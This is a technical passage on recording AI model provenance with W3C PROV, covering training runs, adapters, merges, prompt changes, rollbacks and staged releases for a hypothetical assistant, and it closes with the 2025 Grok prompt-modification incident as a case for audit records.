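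Even when a manifest is meant to list every file in a model's folder, the software that checks the folder may skip some files. The model-signing library ignores git version-control files by default, and an example in Sigstore's *model_signing* also leaves out the model's README. These omissions are fairly harmless, but Sigstore's *Releases* lists an option to ignore any file in the folder that the manifest doesn't list. With that option on, the check would still pass if the folder contained an extra adapter, so an investigator should ask for the settings of the check as well as its result.

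*PROV Dictionary* (De Nies, Coppens and colleagues, 2013) extends PROV with a partial solution. A dictionary is a collection in which every member has a key, such as "weights" or "system prompt", and each key has only one member. Its contents count as completely known if the record traces it back to an empty dictionary through a series of insertions and removals. This works because the extension assumes that no unknown changes accompany an insertion or removal. Inserting a member under an existing key replaces the old member, which suits prompt edits.

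```
entity(ex:empty, [ prov:type='prov:EmptyDictionary' ])
entity(ex:C17, [ prov:type='prov:Dictionary' ])
entity(ex:C18, [ prov:type='prov:Dictionary' ])
prov:derivedByInsertionFrom(ex:C17, ex:empty,
  {("weights", ex:B2), ("system prompt", ex:P7),
   ("question filter", ex:question-filter-3),
   ("reply filter", ex:reply-filter-5),
   ("settings", ex:settings-12), ("routing", ex:routing-4),
   ("serving code", ex:code-31)})
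prov:derivedByInsertionFrom(ex:C18, ex:C17, {("system prompt", ex:P8)})
```

From these lines a program can infer that C18 had exactly seven members and that only the prompt had changed. If another record listed an adapter insertion in the step from C17 to C18, it would conflict with these lines under the extension's rules, and a program could flag the conflict.

The method is weak for long histories because losing the record of one step makes the contents of every later configuration uncertain. Birch could avoid this by building each configuration directly from the empty dictionary, but each entry would be longer. W3C also published the extension as a Note, not a Recommendation, so software that follows only the main standard may not support it. For now the hashed manifest is the safer choice, and Birch can add the dictionary for readers whose tools support it.

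With either method, auditors still have to trust Birch that the list is complete. Birch can give them more reason to do so by having each server build the manifest from what it has actually loaded, and not start if it finds a part that the approved manifest doesn't list. The engineer with the experimental adapter would then also have had to change the serving code, which is one of the seven parts.

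## Recording training runs, fine-tunes and merges

A manifest can identify the weights on a server as B2, but it doesn't record how Birch made them. An investigator needs that history if the assistant would have given the same harmful advice under P7, and training the model again won't recover it. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, explain that two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights, because tiny differences in rounding and in the order of calculations build up over millions of steps. They call the record made during training the only authoritative account of how a model was made. "Authoritative" overstates its reliability, since developers write these records about their own work, but usually nothing better exists.

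### The pattern for one run

In PROV, a training run is an activity that uses the starting weights and the datasets, follows a training configuration and generates new weights. A record of Birch's March fine-tune might look like this (the times and hashes are invented).

```
entity(ex:B0, [ ex:hash="sha256:3c91..." ])
entity(ex:B1, [ ex:hash="sha256:a07e..." ])
entity(ex:answers-4, [ ex:hash="sha256:58d2..." ])
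entity(ex:image-22, [ ex:hash="sha256:0bf5..." ])
entity(ex:config-9, [ prov:type='prov:Plan', ex:hash="sha256:e6b3..." ])
agent(ex:birch, [ prov:type='prov:Organization' ])

activity(ex:tune, 2026-03-09T08:00:00Z, 2026-03-11T17:30:00Z)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:tune, ex:birch, ex:config-9)

used(ex:u1; ex:tune, ex:B0, -, [ prov:role="starting weights" ])
used(ex:u2; ex:tune, ex:answers-4, -, [ prov:role="training data" ])
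used(ex:u3; ex:tune, ex:config-9, -, [ prov:role="configuration" ])
used(ex:u4; ex:tune, ex:image-22, -, [ prov:role="training software" ])
wasGeneratedBy(ex:g1; ex:B1, ex:tune, 2026-03-11T17:28:00Z)

wasDerivedFrom(ex:B1, ex:B0, ex:tune, ex:g1, ex:u1)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:B1, ex:answers-4, ex:tune, ex:g1, ex:u2)
```

The names before the semicolons, such as `ex:u1` and `ex:g1`, each identify one use or generation. The derivation from B0 to B1 can then record that B0 entered the run `ex:tune` through the use `ex:u1` and that B1 came out of it through the generation `ex:g1`. PROV also accepts the short form `wasDerivedFrom(ex:B1, ex:B0)`, which is enough when one set of weights goes in and one comes out. If a run loads three models and saves two, a reader needs the full form to tell which result came from which input.

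The `prov:role` attribute records what each entity was used for. A model can enter a run as the starting weights, as a judge of another model's replies, or only for comparison, and an investigator would treat these uses differently. PROV has no standard list of roles, so Alder and Birch would have to agree on one before a program could search both companies' records by role.

The configuration `ex:config-9` is the plan in the association, and it also has a `used` line because the training program read the file. Birch should add the actual settings to the activity as attributes, because people don't always follow their plans. If an engineer lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) by hand on the second day, the file would still contain the old value. W3C says one reason to record a plan is to check the activity against it. Birch can also record who wrote the configuration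 and which earlier one it came from.

`ex:image-22` is a saved copy of all the software on the training machines, which is too much to list by hand. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for collecting data, training models and serving them, and found that it depended on 11,508 packages. A hash of the saved copy identifies the packages used in training. The record should also name the chips and their driver versions, because both can change the numerical results.

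### The two runs behind B2

Birch's preference training took two runs. In the first, Birch trained a separate reward model, R1, to give higher scores to the replies that people had preferred. In the second, Birch trained B1 to write replies that R1 scored highly.

```
activity(ex:train-reward, 2026-05-11T09:00:00Z, 2026-05-12T02:00:00Z)
used(ex:u5; ex:train-reward, ex:B1, -, [ prov:role="starting weights" ])
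used(ex:u6; ex:train-reward, ex:pairs-2, -, [ prov:role="human preferences" ])
wasGeneratedBy(ex:g2; ex:R1, ex:train-reward, 2026-05-12T02:00:00Z)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:R1, ex:B1, ex:train-reward, ex:g2, ex:u5)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:R1, ex:pairs-2, ex:train-reward, ex:g2, ex:u6)

activity(ex:prefer, 2026-05-28T07:00:00Z, 2026-06-02T16:10:00Z)
used(ex:u7; ex:prefer, ex:B1, -, [ prov:role="starting weights" ])
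used(ex:u8; ex:prefer, ex:questions-3, -, [ prov:role="practice questions" ])
used(ex:u9; ex:prefer, ex:R1, -, [ prov:role="reward model" ])
wasGeneratedBy(ex:g3; ex:B2, ex:prefer, 2026-06-02T16:10:00Z)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:B2, ex:B1, ex:prefer, ex:g3, ex:u7)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:B2, ex:questions-3, ex:prefer, ex:g3, ex:u8)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:B2, ex:R1, ex:prefer, ex:g3, ex:u9)
```

Both runs also need lines for the plan, the software and Birch's part in the work, as in March. The people who compared the replies followed written guidance, which is the plan of the activity that produced `ex:pairs-2`. Some companies train directly on the pairs without a reward model, so their records have a single run that uses the pairs as training data.

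### Use without derivation

A training program can load data that never affects the model, like the paint that W3C's painter mixed but never put on the canvas. Suppose `ex:answers-4` contains 40,000 examples, and the program loads them all but drops 3,000 for being too long. The March record is then too broad, because it derives B1 from the whole file. If one of the dropped examples contained advice like what the customer received, an investigator could waste days on text that never affected the weights. Birch can avoid this by recording the filtering as a separate activity.

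```
activity(ex:filter, -, -)
used(ex:filter, ex:answers-4, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:answers-4-kept, ex:filter, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:answers-4-dropped, ex:filter, -)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:answers-4-kept, ex:answers-4)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:answers-4-dropped, ex:answers-4)
```

The training run then uses only `ex:answers-4-kept`. Birch should still keep the dropped examples so an auditor can check whether the filter removed the right ones.

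Validation data are harder to classify because they never adjust a weight but can determine which checkpoint the company releases. Engineers hold these examples back from training and use them to compare checkpoints. A `used` line with the role "validation data" is accurate but doesn't show that influence. Birch could record the choice as a separate activity that uses the candidate checkpoints and their scores and generates a written decision.

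The reward model, R1, is the opposite case from the dropped examples. B2 contains none of R1's weights, and Birch doesn't load R1 when it serves the assistant, so R1 is not a part of C17 or C18. But Birch would have obtained different weights with a different reward model, so the derivation line from B2 to R1 is justified. The line is also useful because an investigator who examined only the parts of the running service would not find R1, which could explain the harm if it gave high scores to confident medical advice, right or wrong.

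### Adapters, merges and interrupted runs

The examples below use short derivations to save space. A real record should name the activity, generation and use, as above.

**Adapters.** Suppose Birch later trains an adapter, A1, to improve the assistant's French.

```
used(ex:tune-french, ex:B2, -, [ prov:role="frozen base weights" ])
used(ex:tune-french, ex:french-1, -, [ prov:role="training data" ])
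wasGeneratedBy(ex:A1, ex:tune-french, -)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:A1, ex:B2)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:A1, ex:french-1)
```

B2 does not change, so it needs no new entity. The adapter's derivation from B2 matters because an adapter works properly only with the exact weights it was trained on. Cesarano and Monperrus warn that loading it onto a different version has undefined results, and that no standard tool enforces the match. An auditor can check the match by comparing the base weights in the adapter's derivation with the weights in the service configuration. If Birch merges the adapter into B2 and saves the combined weights, the merge is another activity and the combined weights are a new entity, derived from both B2 and the adapter.

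**Merges.** Engineers can also combine two trained models without further training, for example by averaging their weights. Suppose Birch merges B2 with K1, another company's fine-tune of B0.

```
used(ex:merge, ex:B2, -, [ prov:role="source weights", ex:share="60%" ])
used(ex:merge, ex:K1, -, [ prov:role="source weights", ex:share="40%" ])
wasGeneratedBy(ex:M1, ex:merge, -)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:M1, ex:B2)
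wasDerivedFrom(ex:M1, ex:K1)
```

M1 inherits from both models and all their ancestors, and it descends from B0 by two routes. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto, two established schemes for recording how software was built, cannot represent histories with several parents that cross company boundaries. PROV can represent several parents because each one gets its own derivation. However, it cannot supply K1's history if the other company never recorded it.

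In **distillation**, a company trains a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. For example, Birch might use B2 to write replies and then train a smaller model on them.

```
used(ex:write-replies, ex:B2, -, [ prov:role="teacher" ])
used(ex:write-replies, ex:questions-5, -, [ prov:role="questions" ])
wasGeneratedBy(ex:replies-5, ex:write-replies, -)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:replies-5, ex:B2)

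used(ex:train-student, ex:S0, -, [ prov:role="starting weights" ])
used(ex:train-student, ex:replies-5, -, [ prov:role="training data" ])
wasGeneratedBy(ex:S1, ex:train-student, -)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:S1, ex:S0)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:S1, ex:replies-5)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:S1, ex:B2, [ prov:type='ex:Distillation' ])
```

The student may contain none of B2's weights, so comparing hashes or even individual weights would not connect it to B2. The last line is a shortcut across both activities, so it cannot name just one run. Birch should include it anyway, because a teacher can pass on traits that are hard to see in the data, and someone searching for every model affected by a fault in B2 would otherwise have to think to check the datasets. If Birch used another company's teacher through an API, the record may contain only an alias, which is much weaker evidence.

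**Quantisation.** A single activity uses B2 and generates `ex:B2-4bit`. Some methods run sample text through the model to decide how to round each weight, in which case the text is another entity the activity uses. The number format and rounding method belong in the plan. Operators often keep the original name for the quantised model, so a missing quantisation record is easy to overlook.

**Resumed runs.** Suppose the March run had crashed after step 6,000, and Birch had resumed it from a checkpoint saved at step 5,000. The record should then contain two activities, with the checkpoint generated by the first and used by the second.

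```
activity(ex:tune-a, 2026-03-09T08:00:00Z, 2026-03-10T15:12:00Z)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:step-5000, ex:tune-a, 2026-03-10T10:00:00Z)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:optimiser-5000, ex:tune-a, 2026-03-10T10:00:00Z)

activity(ex:tune-b, 2026-03-10T18:00:00Z, 2026-03-12T09:00:00Z)
used(ex:tune-b, ex:step-5000, -, [ prov:role="starting weights" ])
used(ex:tune-b, ex:optimiser-5000, -, [ prov:role="optimiser state" ])
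wasGeneratedBy(ex:B1, ex:tune-b, 2026-03-12T09:00:00Z)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:B1, ex:step-5000)
```

The optimiser state consists of running averages that the training program uses to decide how far to move each weight. If Birch had resumed without it, training would have taken a different course. The first run processed the examples in the thousand steps between the checkpoint and the crash, but the resulting weight adjustments were lost. PROV has a shorthand, `wasInformedBy(ex:tune-b, ex:tune-a)`, for one activity using something that another produced. It omits what was passed on, so an audit record should not rely on it.

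### When to call a model a revision

W3C expects a revision to contain substantial content from the original. This is harder to judge for weights than for a document, since a full fine-tune may change every number slightly. A workable rule is to use `prov:Revision` when the new model started from the old one's weights and replaces it.

| New entity | Earlier entity | Is `prov:Revision` appropriate? |
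|---|---|---|
| B2 | B1 | Yes. Birch continued training B1 and meant B2 to replace it |
| B1 | B0 | Arguable. B1 started from B0, but Alder still publishes B0 as a separate product |
| A second French adapter, trained further from A1 | A1 | Yes |
| Adapter A1 | B2 | No. A1 contains none of B2's weights |
| Merged model M1 | B2 or K1 | Usually not. M1 has two parents, and neither is plainly the original |
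| Student S1 | B2 | No. S1 learned from B2's replies |
| `ex:B2-4bit` | B2 | Arguable. A label such as `ex:Quantisation` is more informative |
| A new model trained from B0 on corrected data | B1 | No, because Birch did not make it from B1 at all |

The last case is the most likely to mislead. Birch might reasonably market the new model as version 2 of B1, but only the dataset was revised. If the record called the model a revision of B1, an investigator would look for faults from B1's training that the new model could not have inherited. PROV lets a derivation have several types, so Birch can combine `prov:Revision` with more specific labels of its own.

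### How finely to record

A more detailed record lets an auditor answer more questions. An epoch is one pass through the training data. A batch is the small group of examples the program processes before it adjusts the weights.

| Level | What the record adds | A question it lets an auditor ask |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Inputs, settings and results | Did B2's training use data that a customer had asked Birch to delete? |
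| Epoch | Test scores after each pass | Did the model get worse late in training? |
| Checkpoint | The hash of each saved copy of the weights | At which checkpoint does the fault first appear? |
| Batch | The examples in each batch and the model's error on them | Which examples did the model process between two checkpoints? |

Checkpoints and batches are most useful together. If the fault is absent at step 4,000 and present at step 5,000, and each batch holds 64 examples, the auditor can use the batch log to narrow the search to 64,000 examples. This does not prove that any of them caused the fault, which may have been building up since before step 4,000. The auditor also needs the checkpoints themselves. A hundred copies of B2's weights, at 120 gigabytes each, would take up 12 terabytes, but if a checkpoint is deleted, its hash is useful only if somebody finds another copy.

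*Provenance Data in the Machine Learning Lifecycle in Computational Science and Engineering* (Souza, Azevedo and colleagues, 2019) describes recording the start and end of every batch while training models to recognise geological structures in seismic surveys. Each run produced about 15,000 events, and the whole project produced about 30 million three-part statements. In the paper's example code, a batch's entry holds an identifier and the model's error, so an auditor would need another file to see which examples the batch contained.

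Detailed measurements also make PROV files large. In *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems*, Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025) reduced one record from about 40 megabytes to under 3 by moving the measurements into a file format designed for numbers. If Birch does this, the PROV record should include a hash of the separate file. Otherwise, somebody could replace the measurements and the record would not show it.

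*ProvQML* (2026) describes an even more detailed record for models trained through database queries. For each iteration, the system stores the combined adjustment and the data that contributed to it. Its developers tested it with five learning algorithms and four datasets. Doing the same for B2 would mean storing an adjustment for each of 60 billion weights at every step, which is hardly practical.

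Birch has a similar choice about how finely to record the data. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of work on language models, lists six levels at which data can be traced: the open web, datasets, documents, chunks of documents, sentences, and tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). A hash of the whole dataset proves which file Birch used, but only if Birch has kept the file. If Birch records a hash of every document, an auditor with an exact copy of a document can check whether it was in the dataset even after the file is gone.

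For a fine-tune like Birch's, a sensible compromise is to record one activity for each run, one entity for each saved checkpoint, and a hash for each training document. The batch log can be kept outside PROV, with its hash in the record. Recording epochs adds little, because companies often fine-tune language models for only a few passes through the data.

### Tools that capture the record

Researchers built most of the existing tools to reproduce and compare their own experiments, and few designed them for audits in which the developer may want to hide something. The tools largely depend on the honesty of the people who install them. They still save a good deal of work, and in practice they differ mainly in how much an engineer has to remember to record.

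PROV-ML, which Souza and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a vocabulary that combines PROV with ML Schema, an existing set of terms for machine learning. It has separate terms for training, validation and testing, and for settings, models and test scores, which makes queries easier to write. In *Workflow Provenance in the Lifecycle of Scientific Machine Learning* (Souza, Azevedo and colleagues, 2020), selecting the training stage in a query took one clause with PROV-ML and four without it. IBM's ProvLake, the system that collected the records, could follow data through several programs, from raw seismic files to finished models, but it recorded only the steps where engineers had added a call at the start and end.

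Many companies already use MLflow, an open-source program that logs the settings, scores and files of each run. With little extra work, they can use MLflow2PROV to convert these logs into PROV and add the code's history from Git, the standard system for tracking changes to software. However, *DLProv* (Pina et al., 2025) points out that MLflow2PROV misses any data preparation that neither MLflow nor Git recorded, and that details from Git can crowd the graph. Pina et al. were promoting a competing tool, but their first criticism is hard to dispute, since a converter cannot recover what nobody logged.

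yProv4ML, which Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025) present in *yProv4ML*, has calls much like MLflow's and writes PROV directly. Some information, such as the required software libraries, is captured automatically, while engineers add calls for settings, scores, energy use and checkpoints. When many processors share a run, each process writes its own file, and a PROV collection can link them. The newer version has one default that matters for audits: it treats a logged item as an output unless the engineer marks it as an input. If someone at Birch forgot the mark, B0 could appear in the record as a product of the run that started from it.

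DLProv can export a PROV file to be deployed with a model, so that whoever receives the model also receives its history. To use the general version, engineers must add calls to DLProv in the training program. A version for Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, works automatically once an engineer has chosen which settings to capture. In Pina et al.'s example, two of the seven settings are switched off. Leaving settings out is harmless in an experiment, but in an audit it would let the company under investigation decide what to omit. The Keras version also works with only one release of Keras.

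Tribuo, a machine-learning library from Oracle Labs, relies least on people remembering what they did. It builds the history as it trains and stores it inside the model, including hashes of the training data, the settings and the random seeds (Pocock, 2021). This makes the record hard to confuse with another model's. A company can also replace the record with a hash that points to a private database, which could help Birch share a model without revealing its data. But the automatic record covers only work done within the library, which is designed for tasks such as classification and anomaly detection, so Birch could not use it to fine-tune B0. Storing the history inside the model also does not stop the model's owner from editing both.

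| Tool | What it captures | What it automates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROV-ML on ProvLake | Data preparation, training down to single batches, test scores | Links between steps, once engineers have added the calls | Steps without calls |
| MLflow2PROV | MLflow logs and code history | Conversion to PROV | Anything absent from MLflow and Git |
| yProv4ML | Settings, scores, files, checkpoints, energy use | Software details and the PROV file | Items nobody logs; inputs need marking |
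| DLProv | Data preparation, settings, scores, hardware, the person responsible | Export to PROV; capture of chosen settings in the Keras version | Settings and steps nobody selects |
| Tribuo | Data hashes, transformations, settings, seeds | Nearly everything within the library | Work outside the library, including most language-model training |

### What recording costs

Recording slowed training only slightly in the published tests. Souza and colleagues tested PROV-ML with eight training jobs on 48 GPUs, a small part of a cluster with 393 nodes and 946 GPUs. Recording added 8.6 seconds to a running time of 21.3 minutes, an overhead of 0.67%.

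Pina et al. compared DLProv with MLflow on one computer with two GPUs and ran each test ten times. They trained a small network to read handwritten digits, and a larger one, ResNet50, to recognise 100 kinds of object.

| Test | Extra time with DLProv | Extra time with MLflow |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 50 epochs | 1.39% | 5.84% |
| Digits, 100 epochs | 1.39% | 4.49% |
| Objects, 50 epochs | 1.00% | 4.27% |
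| Objects, 100 epochs | 0.52% | 5.67% |

Differences this small are difficult to measure. In the first trials of the 50-epoch object test, training took longer without recording than with DLProv, until the researchers restricted which processor cores the program could use. DLProv's advantage over MLflow is probably real, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

None of these tests involved a large language model. Logging events would probably slow a large language model's training proportionally less, because each step takes longer. Hashing would take more time, because reading and hashing B2's 120 gigabytes might take a few minutes for every checkpoint, although a separate machine could do it while training continues.

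ProvLake and DLProv keep overhead low partly by sending their records in the background, so training does not wait for them to arrive. This suits experiments better than audits. In ProvLake's fastest setting, up to 50 requests waited in memory with no copy on disk, so a crash could lose the latest events. Saving a copy to disk as well made a difference of less than 0.1%. Birch should save that copy and stop the run if recording fails.

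### Fine-tunes of large language models

Work published in 2026 deals more directly with language models, though it mostly sets out what to record. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) proposes a record based on PROV's ideas for models that process clinical text. For each training run, the record should include at least the model's configuration, the exact code version, the settings, the computing environment and the checkpoints. It is meant to show, among other things, what changed between two versions of a model that made the newer one worse, which is close to what Birch's investigator wants to know. For a fine-tune, Birch should add the hash of the starting weights.

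*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a project that adapted DeepSeek's V4-Flash model to planning problems such as staffing and delivery routes. The team first trained the model further on documents about such problems, then fine-tuned it on worked solutions. V4-Flash had itself produced many of those solutions, so it belongs in the lineage graph twice, as the starting weights and as a source of training data.

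The team also planned a comparison that auditors seldom get, fine-tuning the original model with and without the earlier stage while keeping the data, settings and number of steps the same. In PROV, the two fine-tuning runs would have identical `used` lines except for the starting weights, so a difference in the results would be good evidence about the earlier stage. Birch has no such pair for B2. It could create one after an incident by repeating the preference training from B0, but only if it had recorded the original run in enough detail to copy it.

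*Project Greenhouse* (2026) looks beyond single companies. It represents each training step as one link from all its inputs to its result, equivalent to a PROV activity with its `used` and `wasGeneratedBy` lines. If researchers everywhere published such links in a common format, anyone could find all the fine-tunes of a particular model in Qwen, a widely used family of open-weight models. Alder would need the same kind of search to find every company that had built on B0. The paper suggests that an AI agent could fill some of the gaps by reading new publications and extracting the links. These would be asserted links, no more reliable than the publications and the agent's reading of them, and they would omit any company that had published nothing about its model.

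## Recording changes to a model in service

A record of training runs won't show a change that involved no training, such as Birch's edit to the system prompt on 14 June.

The record of such a change needs two activities. In the first, someone makes a new part, such as a prompt. In the second, someone puts that part into service, which creates a new service configuration (the collection of parts used to produce each reply). The record of the edit from P7 to P8 might begin like this.

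```
activity(ex:write-P8, 2026-06-14T09:20:00Z, 2026-06-14T09:45:00Z)
used(ex:write-P8, ex:P7, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:P8, ex:write-P8, 2026-06-14T09:45:00Z)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:P8, ex:P7, [ prov:type='prov:Revision' ])

activity(ex:deploy-18, 2026-06-14T09:58:00Z, 2026-06-14T10:00:00Z)
used(ex:deploy-18, ex:P8, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:C18, ex:deploy-18, 2026-06-14T10:00:00Z)
```

Weeks may pass between the two activities, and different people may carry them out. If the part already exists, Birch needs to record only the second activity. Every change in the table below creates a new configuration as well as the part listed.

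| Change | New part | Activity that made the part | What to keep for replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to the system prompt | The new text | Writing the prompt | The full text, including anything that software adds before the model receives it |
| New filter | The filter's rules, or its weights if it is a model | Writing the rules or training the filter | The rules or weights, and the score at which the filter blocks a message |
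| New sampling settings, which control how randomly the software picks each word | The settings file | Editing the file | All the settings, and the random seed for each reply |
| Adapter swapped in | None, if Birch had already trained the adapter | The earlier training run | The adapter, its base weights and the strength at which the software applies it |
| Activations steered at run time | The steering vector | Computing the vector from sample texts | The vector, where in the model the software adds it, and at what strength |
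| Requests routed to another model | The routing rules | Editing the rules | The rules, the model chosen for each request, and that model's own configuration |
| Serving code updated | The new build of the software | Building the software | A copy of the build, the compiler version and options, and the type of chip |

Steering is the easiest of these changes to overlook because it leaves the weights files and the prompt the same. While the model runs, an operator adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to a reply. This can make the replies more formal, for example. The manifest for C18 had no line for steering, so Birch should add one, even if the entry is "none".

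A company that uses Birch's API might choose its own sampling settings for each request, and those belong in the entry for the reply, not in Birch's configuration. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that a replay can also depend on the state of any tools, the documents the service looked up and a supplier's updates. Birch can save copies of its own parts, but if it routes some questions to another company's model, it can probably save only the version name that company reports.

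### Ending the configuration, not the prompt

W3C defines invalidation as the start of an entity's destruction, cessation or expiry, after which the entity is no longer available for use. Its examples include a painting lost in a plane accident and a drinks offer that expires when happy hour ends. An engineer who had just replaced P7 might reasonably think it had expired too and mark it as invalidated at 10:00. Eight hours later, the record would contain these two lines.

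```
wasInvalidatedBy(ex:P7, ex:deploy-18, 2026-06-14T10:00:00Z)
used(ex:rollback, ex:P7, 2026-06-14T18:00:00Z)
```

The records that the edit invalidated P7 and that the rollback later used it contradict each other, because PROV's constraints require every use of an entity to precede its invalidation. But a program that checks only the official constraints would accept both records. Clocks on different systems may disagree, so the constraints ignore clock times when checking the order of events, as De Nies explains. The program would therefore infer that the rollback used P7 before the edit invalidated it. It may warn about the times, but it doesn't have to. The next replacement of P7 would create another conflict, because two invalidations of the same entity must be simultaneous.

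Birch could avoid the conflict by leaving out the `used` line and listing P7 as a member of the new configuration. PROV has no rule about when a collection's members must exist, so no standard check would report an error. But the record would then describe a service running on a prompt that no longer existed.

C17, the configuration that contained P7, ended at 10:00, but P7 stayed in Birch's files all day. The remedy is to invalidate only the configuration, not its parts, and then record the rollback as a new configuration, C19, made from the old parts.

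```
wasInvalidatedBy(ex:C17, ex:deploy-18, 2026-06-14T10:00:00Z)

activity(ex:rollback, 2026-06-14T17:58:00Z, 2026-06-14T18:00:00Z)
used(ex:rollback, ex:manifest-17, -, [ prov:role="list of parts" ])
used(ex:rollback, ex:P7, -, [ prov:role="restored prompt" ])
wasInvalidatedBy(ex:C18, ex:rollback, 2026-06-14T18:00:00Z)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:C19, ex:rollback, 2026-06-14T18:00:00Z)

entity(ex:C17, [ prov:type='prov:Collection', ex:manifest="sha256:9be4..." ])
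entity(ex:C19, [ prov:type='prov:Collection', ex:manifest="sha256:9be4..." ])
specializationOf(ex:C19, ex:assistant)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:C19, ex:C18, [ prov:type='prov:Revision' ])

hadMember(ex:C19, ex:B2)
hadMember(ex:C19, ex:P7)
hadMember(ex:C19, ex:question-filter-3)
hadMember(ex:C19, ex:reply-filter-5)
hadMember(ex:C19, ex:settings-12)
hadMember(ex:C19, ex:routing-4)
hadMember(ex:C19, ex:code-31)
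```

The rollback can't use C17, which had ended eight hours earlier. The record instead names `ex:manifest-17`, the saved file that lists C17's parts, because that file is a separate entity and was still available.

C17 and C19 have the same manifest hash because they have the same parts and the manifest contains no dates. PROV allows two entities to share a value. The match is evidence that the rollback restored everything. If an engineer had also changed a filter that afternoon and forgotten to change it back, the hashes would differ. But if a log entry contains only the hash, an auditor can't tell whether the reply was given before the incident or after the rollback, so Birch should log the configuration's name as well.

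Birch should record a part as invalidated only when it deletes the last copy. If it deleted the last copy of B1's weights in July, an investigator who read the invalidation line would know not to ask for them.

A missing invalidation line doesn't show that a configuration is still running. PROV's rules let a program infer from any `entity` line that the entity ended at some unknown time. To show that C19 was still running on 20 June, Birch needs evidence from that day, such as log entries for replies that used it.

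A rollback also leaves existing conversations unchanged. Suppose another customer started a conversation at 17:50 and continued it at 18:05. The later reply comes from C19, but the model's input includes its earlier replies, which it generated under P8. An investigator who sees only "C19" could wrongly rule out the edited prompt as a cause.

### Staged releases

Companies often release a change to a small share of users first and extend it if nothing goes wrong. Suppose Birch had released P8 this way, to 5% of conversations at 10:00, 50% at 13:00 and 100% at 16:00.

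```
activity(ex:release-18, 2026-06-14T10:00:00Z, 2026-06-14T16:00:00Z)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:release-18, ex:birch, ex:schedule-18)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:C18, ex:release-18, 2026-06-14T10:00:00Z)
wasInvalidatedBy(ex:C17, ex:release-18, 2026-06-14T16:00:00Z)
```

C17 and C18 would then both have been in service for six hours. The harmful advice at 15:20 could have come from either with about equal probability, and auditors could not tell which from any timestamp.

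The share of messages sent to each configuration should be recorded outside the configurations. Otherwise, raising one share from 5% to half would change the routing entry in both manifests and create two more configurations, even though each would handle messages as before. Birch can put the percentages in the release schedule, `ex:schedule-18`, and use the routing entry only for choices within a configuration, such as sending difficult questions to a larger model.

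Each reply then needs its own configuration identifier. In PROV, answering a message is an activity that uses a configuration.

```
activity(ex:answer-88213, 2026-06-14T15:20:04Z, 2026-06-14T15:20:11Z)
used(ex:answer-88213, ex:message-88213, -)
used(ex:answer-88213, ex:C18, 2026-06-14T15:20:04Z)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:reply-88213, ex:answer-88213, 2026-06-14T15:20:11Z)
```

PROV treats a use as the instant it begins, so a reply that the assistant started at 17:59:58 and finished after the rollback doesn't conflict with the end of C18 at 18:00. Birch can keep one row per reply in an ordinary log and convert the relevant rows to PROV when an investigator asks, instead of writing these lines a million times a day.

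### Model version attestation

A configuration identifier in Birch's log is an asserted link, because the customer has no copy of it and Birch could alter it after a complaint. An investigator needs stronger evidence, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun call "model version attestation" and define as a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the model version, configuration, retrieved documents and serving context that produced it. Without it, an outsider who tests the assistant in July has to assume it is the same system that gave the advice in June. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list attestation as an open research problem, and note that the EU's AI Act points towards it without defining it.

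Some of the components existed by 2026. Model signing covers the weights files but not the replies. In *PROV-AGENT*, a paper on AI agents, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) extend PROV to record individual calls to a model. Each call is an activity that uses a prompt and a model and generates a response. The record includes details such as the model's provider and temperature (a sampling setting). The team demonstrated this on a planned control system for a metal 3D printer, in which an AI agent consults a model in the cloud about each layer.

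The software runs on the caller's side, so it can record only what the caller knows. A company that built on Birch's API could use the software to keep independent evidence of what it sent and received, but the model's entry might contain only the name `birch-latest`.

Birch could also return a signed receipt with each reply, containing the configuration's name and manifest hash, the time, and a hash of the question and reply. A customer who kept the receipt could later prove which configuration Birch had said produced the reply. Birch could still sign a false identifier. A trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a processor that can sign a statement of what code it ran, would make this harder. The statement would have to cover the prompt, filters and routing as well as the weights, or it would omit the part Birch changed on 14 June.

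The identifier takes too little storage to justify leaving it out. A hash of the usual length is 32 bytes, so storing one with each of a million replies a day takes 32 megabytes a day, or about 12 gigabytes a year. That is a tenth of the size of B2's weights. The other amounts below are rough estimates.

| What Birch keeps for each reply | Size per reply | Size per year |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest hash | 32 bytes | 12 gigabytes |
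| Manifest hash, reply number, time, hash of the exchange, and signature | 152 bytes | 55 gigabytes |
| Full text of the exchange | 10 kilobytes | 3.7 terabytes |

The full text is more expensive to keep and raises privacy problems, so a company may want to delete it sooner. The identifier is worth keeping longer, though an investigator can't learn from it alone what the customer asked.

### Grok's instructions in May and July 2025

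xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. In May 2025, Grok began to mention claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted by Neowin, xAI said that there had been an unauthorised modification to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. PST on 14 May. Whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process for prompts, according to TechCentral's *Grok's South Africa blunder raises alarms over chatbot oversight* (2025).

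Hashes of the weights would not have shown the prompt change in May. A record built from the review system would have misled auditors by listing the approved prompt as the one in force. A manifest that each server built from what it had loaded would have included the new prompt, but only if the server rebuilt the manifest whenever the prompt changed, not just at startup.

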